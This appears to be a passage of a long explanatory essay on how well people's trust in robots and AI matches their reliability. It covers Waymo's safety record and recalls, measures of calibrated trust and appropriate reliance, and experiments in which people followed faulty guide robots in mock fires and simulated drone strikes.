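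Where the cars drive also affects the result. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes generally do less harm. In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, while IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes that people would report. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and they also use different benchmarks. Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which probably raises the human crash rate, whereas Teoh and colleagues used rates for the whole urban area. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

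None of this applies to other driverless cars. Other companies do not publish comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Tests like these can show that a system is unsafe long before it has driven millions of miles on public roads.

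### Recalls and changed conditions

Self-driving cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault in one kind of situation. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

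The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's repair had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

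Waymo issued two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

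According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, California barred Waymo from its freeways that month, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

These faults are consistent with the crash statistics, which measure something else, but they show why a good record supports relying on a robot only in conditions like those in which the record was compiled. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides no estimate of how often the cars fail on a freeway or in a blizzard. It also pools many versions of the software. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so one fault can put thousands of them at risk at once, although one good update can also correct them all.

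The nurse can save time by checking only in conditions where the robot errs more often. Suppose its overall error rate of 2 per cent combines a rate of 0.5 per cent by day, when it makes 80 per cent of its trips, with a rate of 8 per cent at night. The daytime rate is below the threshold for checking, and the night rate is well above it. If she checks only at night, and stays alert, her expected loss is 0.76 minutes per trip, compared with 1.2 if she checks every trip. If the hospital then moves the pharmacy or updates the robot's software, she should go back to checking every delivery until she has a new record to judge by.

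### Harm that cannot be undone

An error does less harm when someone can still correct it. If a robot delivers the wrong medicine an hour before the patient is due to take it, a pharmacist who notices has time to telephone the ward. Hospitals can therefore make relying on robots safer by giving people time to correct errors, even if the robots make just as many.

Irreversible harm calls for caution because people usually learn a machine's error rate by letting it make errors, and they cannot reasonably learn that way when each error may kill someone. But if *H* already reflects how bad a patient's death is, adding a further penalty because death is permanent counts the same harm twice.

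In such cases, the upper limit from the rule of three is a more sensible guide than a best guess. For the dangerous medicine, an alert check is worthwhile whenever the robot errs more than once in 9,000 trips. The nurse would need about 27,000 trips without an error to show that she could safely drop the check. That would take two and a half years on a ward with 30 deliveries a day. Until then, she should check the medicine or, if the robot still errs on 2 per cent of trips, fetch it herself.

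### People who never chose to rely

A wrong medicine mainly harms the patient. If the nurse counted only her own inconvenience, say ten minutes of apologies and paperwork, her threshold for checking would rise from 1.1 to 11 per cent, and she would stop checking a robot that gives one patient in 50 the wrong drug. The decision rule gives a defensible answer only if *H* includes harm to everyone affected.

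Pedestrians have even less control than patients. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Later, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. None of these people had chosen to rely on a robot, and none could check its decisions.

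Pedestrians don't choose to rely on human drivers either, and Waymo reports that its cars have 93 per cent fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with injuries to cyclists than the human benchmark. If those figures are even roughly right, most pedestrians have reason to prefer Waymo's cars. Some groups could still be worse off, even if the average improves. For example, robotaxis that pass school buses could make the street more dangerous for children getting off a bus while making it safer for pedestrians in general.

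Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, raise the similar problem of how society should weigh smaller short-term risks against larger safety gains later. Early deployment may save more lives overall if it helps the technology improve, but the people injured by early cars may not be the ones who benefit.

Fewer injuries overall are a strong reason to allow robotaxis. But pedestrians cannot avoid a company that hides its safety record as easily as passengers can. A company that puts robots on public streets therefore owes bystanders enough information to judge the risk, as well as prompt repairs and compensation. US companies still have to report crashes but not mileage, so people living near most companies' robotaxis cannot find out how often those cars crash per mile.

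## What it means for trust to be calibrated

A nurse deciding whether to check a robot's delivery rarely knows the robot's error rate, so she relies on how much she trusts it. How good her decisions are depends on how well that trust matches what the robot can do. Researchers have defined a good match in several ways, and a person can meet one definition but not another.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

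Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. They draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and undertrust below it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

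Their third term, specificity, has two forms. Someone with high functional specificity may trust a cart's steering but not its door sensor. Someone with high temporal specificity trusts the cart less as soon as conditions get worse, instead of going by its long-term average performance.

The delivery robot described earlier was on time for about 98 per cent of its deliveries overall, but only 80 per cent at night. A nurse who expects 98 per cent at any hour is calibrated to the robot's overall record, but on the night shift she overtrusts it by about 18 percentage points because her trust does not change with the conditions.

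*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and concluded that people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. In some experiments, however, people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. On Lee and See's graph, their trust would form a line flatter than the diagonal, which indicates poor resolution. People who avoid the ends of a rating scale would produce the same pattern, so part of the effect may come from the questionnaires.

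Functional specificity can also fail. In one study in the review, one inaccurate system led participants to check similar but independent systems more often and to trust them less. In Muir and Moray's experiments, however, operators' distrust did not spread to separate components.

If a person's trust matched a robot's capability for every function at every moment, it would also have good resolution and specificity. These properties need separate names because a person's average trust can match the robot's average performance even when both are poor.

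### Why a matching average is not enough

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 tasks, and a person relies on it in 80 tasks picked at random. Her rate of reliance matches the robot's rate of success. But on average, the robot fails in 16 of the 80 tasks she gives it, and it would have succeeded in 16 of the 20 she does herself. She therefore makes 32 wrong choices, while someone who always relied on the robot would make only 20.

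| | Failures accepted | Successes refused | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Never relies | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Relies on 80 tasks at random | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Relies on 80 tasks, refusing 12 of the failures | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Relies on exactly the 80 successes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who relies on the robot at random in 80 per cent of tasks is mixing two policies. Always relying would lead to 20 wrong choices and never relying would lead to 80, so she can expect the weighted average, 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32. Mixing the two policies cannot give a better expected result than the better policy alone, even if one kind of mistake is more serious than the other.

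Her trust may still be perfectly calibrated, since she is right to expect the robot to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Her mistake is to hand over only 80 per cent of the tasks. Another person with the same expectation could hand over every task and make 12 fewer wrong choices.

To do better than always relying on the robot, she needs resolution, which for single tasks means telling the ones the robot will manage from the ones it will not. If relying on the robot when it fails is as bad as refusing it when it would have succeeded, refusing it for 20 tasks is better than relying on it for them only if it would have failed in more than half. In the fourth row of the table, it would have failed in 12 of the 20, and she makes 16 wrong choices in total.

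Even rough resolution can help when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the robot succeeds in 49 of 50 tasks in clear corridors and 31 of 50 in crowded ones, which is still 80 out of 100 overall. Suppose also that a failure does three times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. By the same reasoning as the rule for when to rely, a person should then refuse any task with more than a 25 per cent chance of failure.

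Someone who knows only the average failure rate of 20 per cent relies on the robot every time, and the 20 failures are as bad for her as 60 unnecessary refusals. Someone who distinguishes the corridors refuses to rely on the robot in the crowded ones. She has one failure and 31 unnecessary refusals, which together are as bad as 34 unnecessary refusals. Both people's trust matches the robot's average performance, but the first person loses almost twice as much as the second.

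### Trust that responds to the robot

Researchers disagree about what to call well-matched trust and about what has to match. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found 16 papers that used the term "calibrated trust", 8 that used "appropriate reliance" and 6 that used "warranted trust". The review defines trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness.

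This definition does not depend on how the person formed the belief. Suppose a nurse trusts a robot because it has a friendly voice, and the robot happens to be as reliable as she thinks. Her trust is calibrated, but only by luck. If a software update makes the robot less reliable without changing its voice, she will trust it as much as before.

Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust (2021), which Mehrotra and colleagues quote, excludes such cases. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The person's trust must therefore change if the system becomes better or worse at keeping a "contract", meaning the particular function that the person counts on. A colleague who reads the robot's error log every month meets this condition, but the nurse does not.

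But trust can be warranted and still be badly calibrated, because the definition requires a causal link but not a strong one. Suppose the robot's success rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent and the colleague's expectation falls from 99 to 95 per cent. Her trust has responded to the change, but she now overtrusts the robot by 45 percentage points instead of 9.

Whether trust is warranted also depends on the contract. Wischnewski and colleagues consider trust based on a humanlike appearance unwarranted, because appearance does not make a machine more reliable. They concede that such trust could be warranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition if the contract included a humanlike appearance. Such a contract might make sense for a companion robot, but hardly for a delivery cart. They also consider trust based on reputation unwarranted, which seems too strict. If a robot's reputation is based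 on its record, it would get worse if the robot's performance did, so trust based on it could pass the causal test.

People can also act well on a mistaken belief. In an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, a driver doubts her satellite navigation but plans to use it because some guidance is better than none. If it guides her correctly, she was right to use it, although she trusted it too little. Many researchers therefore measure what people do with a machine's advice instead of what they believe about it.

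### Counting correct acceptances and refusals

The simplest approach is to count how often people accept correct advice and refuse incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls this the traditional view and found it in 10 of the 22 papers it reviewed. One weakness is that someone who makes the same mistake as the machine counts as over-relying on it, even if the machine's advice didn't influence their decision.

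Schemmer and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, which Raees and Papangelis found in another 10 papers. Participants first decide by themselves, then see the machine's advice and make a final decision. Researchers look only at cases in which the first decision and the advice differ in correctness. As an invented example, suppose a worker and an inspection robot each judge whether 100 metal castings are cracked:

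| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker right at first | 55 | 15 |
| Worker wrong at first | 25 | 5 |

Relative AI reliance is how often the worker switches to the robot's answer in the 25 cases where only the robot was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer in the 15 cases where only she was right. If she switches in 20 of the 25 and keeps her answer in 6 of the 15, her relative AI reliance is 80 per cent and her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. She then gets 81 answers right, compared with 70 by herself and 80 if she had always followed the robot.

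The two measures need to be read together. A worker who followed the robot at random in 70 per cent of disagreements would score about 70 per cent on the first measure and 30 per cent on the second. Random choices give scores that add up to about 100, however often the worker follows the robot. The worker in the example scores 120 in total, so she has some ability to tell when the robot is right.

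For example, explaining the machine's advice could raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance just by making people more willing to agree with the machine, whether or not it was right.

A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If the advice is usually right, they can raise their score just by agreeing with it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be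 due to chance.

Schemmer and colleagues' measures also depend on hindsight. Suppose nothing about a casting indicates who is right when the worker and the robot disagree. The worker would then get the most correct answers on average by always following the robot, which is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, but she would score zero for relative self-reliance.

The method suits robots that give advice better than robots that act, because people must make their own decision before they see the robot's. An inspection robot can wait for a worker to decide, but a hospital cart turns into a corridor without a nurse first choosing a route. Researchers could instead ask people to predict the cart's mistakes, but that would measure their forecasts rather than whether they change their minds.

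### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they appear to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who count mistakes in such experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much under the usual definition.

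They resolve this by separating how often people rely on the machine from how well they choose when to rely on it. A person's reliance level is the probability that she follows the machine when it disagrees with her. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational person who sees the same case and both recommendations, and who chooses whichever has the better expected result. Guo and colleagues then compare four scores:

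- *R*₀, the score from always following the machine or always following the person, whichever is better
- *R*, the ideal person's score
- *R*ᵐ, the score of an ideal person who must follow the machine as often as the real person does, but can choose the best cases in which to do so
- *B*, the real person's score

A person can gain at most Δ = *R* − *R*₀ by combining the two sources of advice. Reliance loss, (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/Δ, is the share of that gain lost by following the machine too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/Δ, is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases.

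For the castings, *R*₀ is 80, the robot's score. *R* would be 95 for an ideal inspector who could tell from each casting whether the robot or the worker was right, because both are wrong in five cases. This inspector would follow the robot in 25 of the 40 disagreements, or 62.5 per cent. The real worker follows it in 29, or 72.5 per cent, so she over-relies on it.

An ideal inspector who also had to follow the robot 29 times would accept its 25 correct answers and 4 of its wrong ones, for a score of 91. The worker scores 81. Her over-reliance accounts for 4 lost correct answers, or 27 per cent of Δ, and her poor discrimination accounts for 10, or 67 per cent. Training her to trust the robot a little less would not fix most of the problem.

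If the tasks give enough clues for an ideal observer to spot the robot's failures, the person who relied on it in 80 random tasks out of 100 has no reliance loss, and her entire loss comes from poor discrimination between its successes and failures. Someone who always relies on the robot loses only by relying too often.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had speculated that the system's explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people over-relied, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Their performance suffered much more because they accepted the system's answers on the wrong questions.

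In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better than they were that even an ideally rational person would have gained little from combining their own judgement with the system's. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. A study like this can make people look bad at judging when to rely on the machine, even though the best policy is almost always to follow it.

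These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal person could have known. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, researchers can't use repeated cases to learn how often each source is right. Guo and colleagues' main estimate assumes the ideal person knew the pattern behind the observed results, so it sets an upper limit on the ideal score. They also calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions.

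The method requires researchers to know the correct answers, how serious each mistake is, and what people would have decided on their own. It also measures reliance rather than trust. If the worker follows the robot because her shift is ending, her score falls just as it would if she trusted it too much.

### What questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure the attitude itself by asking people about it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that 16 papers used a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including some about distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive.

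In Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, designed for robots, respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will do things such as act consistently or malfunction. The full scale has 40 items, and a shorter version has 14. Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust gives separate scores for trust in a robot's performance and in its moral qualities. Some researchers ask only a single question of their own, which is quick but less dependable.

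None of these scores can be compared directly with a success rate. Suppose a nurse gives a robot that succeeds in 80 per cent of its tasks an average of 5.6 on Jian and colleagues' scale. Dividing 5.6 by 7 gives 80 per cent, but the scale starts at 1, so 5.6 is about 77 per cent of the way from bottom to top. Neither figure means that she expects the robot to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Another nurse who expects the same success rate might give lower ratings out of caution, or because she suspects that the robot reports on staff.

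Schaefer's total score averages answers about different qualities, so the percentages are harder to compare than they look. The short version covers communication and feedback as well as malfunctions, so a silent robot that never failed could score well below 100 per cent without anyone undertrusting it.

Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability are on different scales and cannot be compared directly. Most of the papers they reviewed avoided the problem by testing whether people gave higher trust scores to more reliable systems. One study, for example, gave participants systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. If trust rises with reliability, people can tell the systems apart, but they may still trust all of them too much.

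Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, the method Wischnewski and colleagues prefer. This does not solve the problem either, because the correlation can be perfect even if everyone's trust is too high by the same amount. Merritt and colleagues measured how much trust changed when reliability changed, but warned that people whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting.

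One way round the problem is to ask people for the chance that a robot will succeed at each task and then score their forecasts, as meteorologists do with forecasts of rain. A common score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For forecasts grouped by type of task, it has three parts:

score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

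For the robot that succeeds in 98 per cent of tasks in clear corridors and 62 per cent in crowded ones, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A person who forecasts 80 per cent every time has no calibration error on average, but she also has no resolution, so she scores 0.16. A pessimist who forecasts 90 per cent for clear corridors and 54 per cent for crowded ones is 8 points too low each time, but she scores better, at about 0.134, because she distinguishes the two kinds of corridor.

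Strictly speaking, such forecasts measure beliefs rather than the attitude of trust. A person might correctly expect a robot to succeed 98 per cent of the time and still feel uneasy about it. However, only the forecast can be checked against the robot's success rate.

High trust on a questionnaire is not evidence of overtrust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this idea needs testing.

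### What behaviour and bodily signals add

Researchers can measure trust by observing whether people follow a machine's advice, how long they hesitate or how much work they give it. Some calculate the ideal amount of reliance in advance and measure how far people depart from it. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand images over to an automated aid. The researchers could set an ideal number of images to hand over for a given level of reliability and treat anyone who handed over more as overtrusting the aid.

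This standard is clear, but a participant might hand over extra images just to save effort. It also specifies only how many images to hand over, so someone could hand over the right number but choose the wrong ones, like the person who relied in 80 tasks chosen at random.

How much people say they rely on a system is only a rough guide to how much they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.43), and reported reliance accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the system less, perhaps because they were checking its answers.

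People's behaviour reveals least about their trust when they have no choice. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish between systems people cooperate with, accepting or refusing advice each time, and systems to which they delegate a whole task. When people delegate driving to a self-driving car, researchers can observe little except when the driver takes over. A robotaxi passenger cannot take over, so a calm journey reveals little about how much she trusts the car.

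A few studies recorded brain activity, muscle activity, heartbeat or eye movements, which researchers can follow from moment to moment without interrupting the person. This helps because, in one study that Wischnewski and colleagues cite, ratings taken throughout the interaction captured trust better than a single rating at the end. But a faster heartbeat can come from effort or fear, and a person may stop watching a robot because she trusts it or because she is tired. Researchers also can't compare a heart rate directly with a robot's success rate of, say, 80 per cent, so they have to link the signals to ratings or behaviour first. Computer models that infer trust from behaviour face a similar problem.

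Wischnewski and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues both recommend combining questionnaires with observations of behaviour. A mismatch between what people report and what they do can be informative. For example, a nurse who reports low trust in a robot but never checks its deliveries may be overworked, and persuading her to trust it less would not help her patients.

### How often researchers measure calibration

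Nobody seems to have counted what share of all studies of trust in machines measure calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues kept 96 of the more than 1,000 papers they found, but that ratio is not an estimate of the share, because they searched for terms such as "trust calibration" and "overtrust" and rejected papers for several reasons other than not measuring calibration, such as not having been peer-reviewed.

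All 96 papers were chosen because they compared trust with a system's abilities in some way, but only 18 measured how far people's behaviour departed from an ideal. Only two papers were about medicine. The reviewers excluded various other health studies because they tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. By that standard, getting patients to trust a bad system could count as a success.

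Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, nearly 40 per cent measured appropriate trust by asking people, about 26 per cent by observing behaviour and nearly 20 per cent by doing both. The rest presented theories or frameworks without measuring it in an experiment. The review covered only papers about appropriate trust, so these figures show how specialists measure it, not how often other researchers do.

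Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and found 22 papers with an objective measure of appropriate reliance. In 20 of these, the participants were novices, and in 7 the AI system was simulated. Results from such experiments may not apply well to a nurse who has worked with the same robot for a year.

*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reviewed 34 articles on trust between people and robots and found that 10 did not define trust. Nine articles used their own questions to measure trust, seven used validated questionnaires, and eight combined several kinds of measure, such as questionnaires and observations of behaviour. The review did not count how many articles compared people's trust with the robot's performance.

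The studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' review all took place online or in a laboratory, not in the field, where a robot's software and surroundings can change over months and people may stop paying attention to the robot.

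## Why people follow robots they should not

In several experiments, people watched a robot make mistakes and then had to decide whether to follow its instructions. Most did, even when this would have been dangerous in a real emergency. It is less clear whether they misjudged the robot or were relying on the experimenters.

### A guide robot in a mock fire

In the best-known experiment, Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire at Georgia Tech (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the study. Each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For half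 of the 26 participants in the main experiment, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room.

While each participant read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot, although the researchers had expected people to ignore it because it had already led them astray.

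The researchers then tested 16 more people with robots that performed worse. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. For six others, the robot pointed towards a dark room during the emergency, with furniture blocking part of the doorway. Gizmodo reports that two of the six squeezed past a couch into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

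Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 participants, from which one can work out the results of the remaining follow-ups:

| | Participants | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other follow-ups | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

These groups are small. None of the 13 people who had seen the robot navigate badly in the main experiment refused to follow it, but the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The dark-room result comes from six people and shows little more than that some people will follow a robot into a place with no visible way out.

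People had behaved differently in computer simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had participants navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot as a guide. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Either the smoke and alarm or being in a university building changed how people decided.

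### Virtual fires and shootings

Researchers at the University of California, Merced, have since run a larger experiment in virtual reality. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into mortal danger after it got lost and admitted its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean press article, describes an experiment in which about 300 students entered a detailed virtual copy of a real laboratory. A robot took two wrong turns while showing them around the building, then announced an emergency and asked them to follow it. In the fire scenario, a device around the participant's neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard screams and breaking glass. Of those the robot directed towards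 the fire or gunfire, 59 per cent went that way, walking past safe exits or hiding places.

*За роботом хоть в огонь*, published by the Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня, reports that 69 per cent of participants followed a humanlike robot that gestured a great deal, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a less humanlike one. Participants who liked the robot were more likely to follow it, and liking it mattered more than thinking it intelligent.

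For some participants, the robot switched itself off when the emergency began, and all of them immediately fled or hid. This shows that people could find safety and wanted to. The robot's instructions made people do worse than they would have alone.

The research group had described the shooting scenario in 2023 in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues). In the first building, which was peaceful, the robot told participants they could go anywhere and followed them for two minutes while they explored. It then asked them to lead it out by any exit they chose. It also explained that any visible exit would work at any time. In the second building, participants saw simulated people escape through nearby exits, and their room had a large whiteboard to hide behind. The robot first gave them poor advice about hiding and then tried to lead them towards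 a distant exit near the gunman.

Anyone who still followed the robot after all this is very unlikely to have thought that the software allowed no other route. But the experiment took place in virtual reality, so participants risked much less than people in a real fire.

### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

In the evacuation experiments, participants had evidence that the robot was unreliable. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied what people do when they have almost no evidence either way.

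Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes, but its advice was random. It agreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

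To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). The participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
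| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with them, participants almost never changed their answers. When it disagreed in the second experiment, their final answers were worse than chance, and they would have done better to ignore it. They were still more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, and more likely to change answers they were unsure of. In the first experiment, people who changed their answers had an average confidence of 49 per cent in their first choice, compared with 66 per cent for people who kept theirs.

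Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty. That would have been difficult, because two independent observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time disagree in about 40 per cent of trials. In about a third of 12-trial sessions, they would disagree six or more times, so six disagreements are weak evidence that one of them is guessing.

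Changing an answer to match the robot's could even be sensible, given what participants believed. Suppose a person who is right 72 per cent of the time thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the robot to be right in about 61 per cent of disagreements. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. They overtrusted it because they assumed an untested robot was good at the task, not because they ignored failures they had seen.

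### Odd requests and a locked dormitory

People have also complied with robots when there was no emergency or difficult decision. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues had 40 people visit a house where a companion robot behaved either normally or erratically. The robot then asked them to do strange things, such as throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a pot plant and use a password to get into someone's laptop.

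Participants rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked. That depended more on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone. Someone who saw only the questionnaire answers would have thought the robot's faults had made people cautious.

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth and colleagues placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot appeared to be delivering food for an invented company, Robot Grub, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Most of the passers-by who wondered whether the robot was carrying a bomb still opened the door.

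Disguising the robot as a delivery robot raised the share of individuals who let it in from 19 to 76 per cent. The disguise gave people an ordinary reason for the robot to enter, although it did not prove what the robot was carrying. Some may have helped out of politeness or curiosity without judging whether the robot was safe, so opening the door is better evidence of reliance than of trust.

### Authority, hurry, automation bias and humanlike form

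Robinette and colleagues suspected that people saw the guide robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under the time pressure of an emergency. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) wondered how much authority the robot had, and whether people would trust it more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or a panicky student. The mock fire had no human guides, so it can't be used to make this comparison. One of Schneier's readers suggested that the robot was merely a proxy for the person who had told participants to follow it.

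In the drone study, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their minds to agree with it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that participants did so at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not only out of deference. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. In the virtual emergencies, liking the robot predicted following it better than rating it as intelligent did, which suggests that people follow robots for different reasons in different situations.

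Time pressure may make people more likely to follow unreliable robots. According to 홍, the Merced researchers argue that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their instinct to rely on others. But people also follow unreliable robots when they aren't hurried. Participants in the drone study could take as long as they liked over each decision, and nobody at the dormitory was fleeing a fire. None of these experiments compared hurried and unhurried people in otherwise identical conditions, so they don't show how much difference time pressure makes.

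Psychologists studying cockpits and control rooms coined the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to let an automated aid replace their own checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate (errors of commission).

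Walking past an exit sign because a robot points elsewhere looks like an error of commission. The drone study is a less clear case, because participants had only a doubtful memory to rely on, not a dependable instrument. In both cases, "automation bias" is more a description of what people did than an explanation. People might obey an aid to save effort, because they think it has better information, or because they expect others to blame them less if it is wrong. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook's laboratory is also studying when people feel they are no longer responsible because the robot is "in charge".

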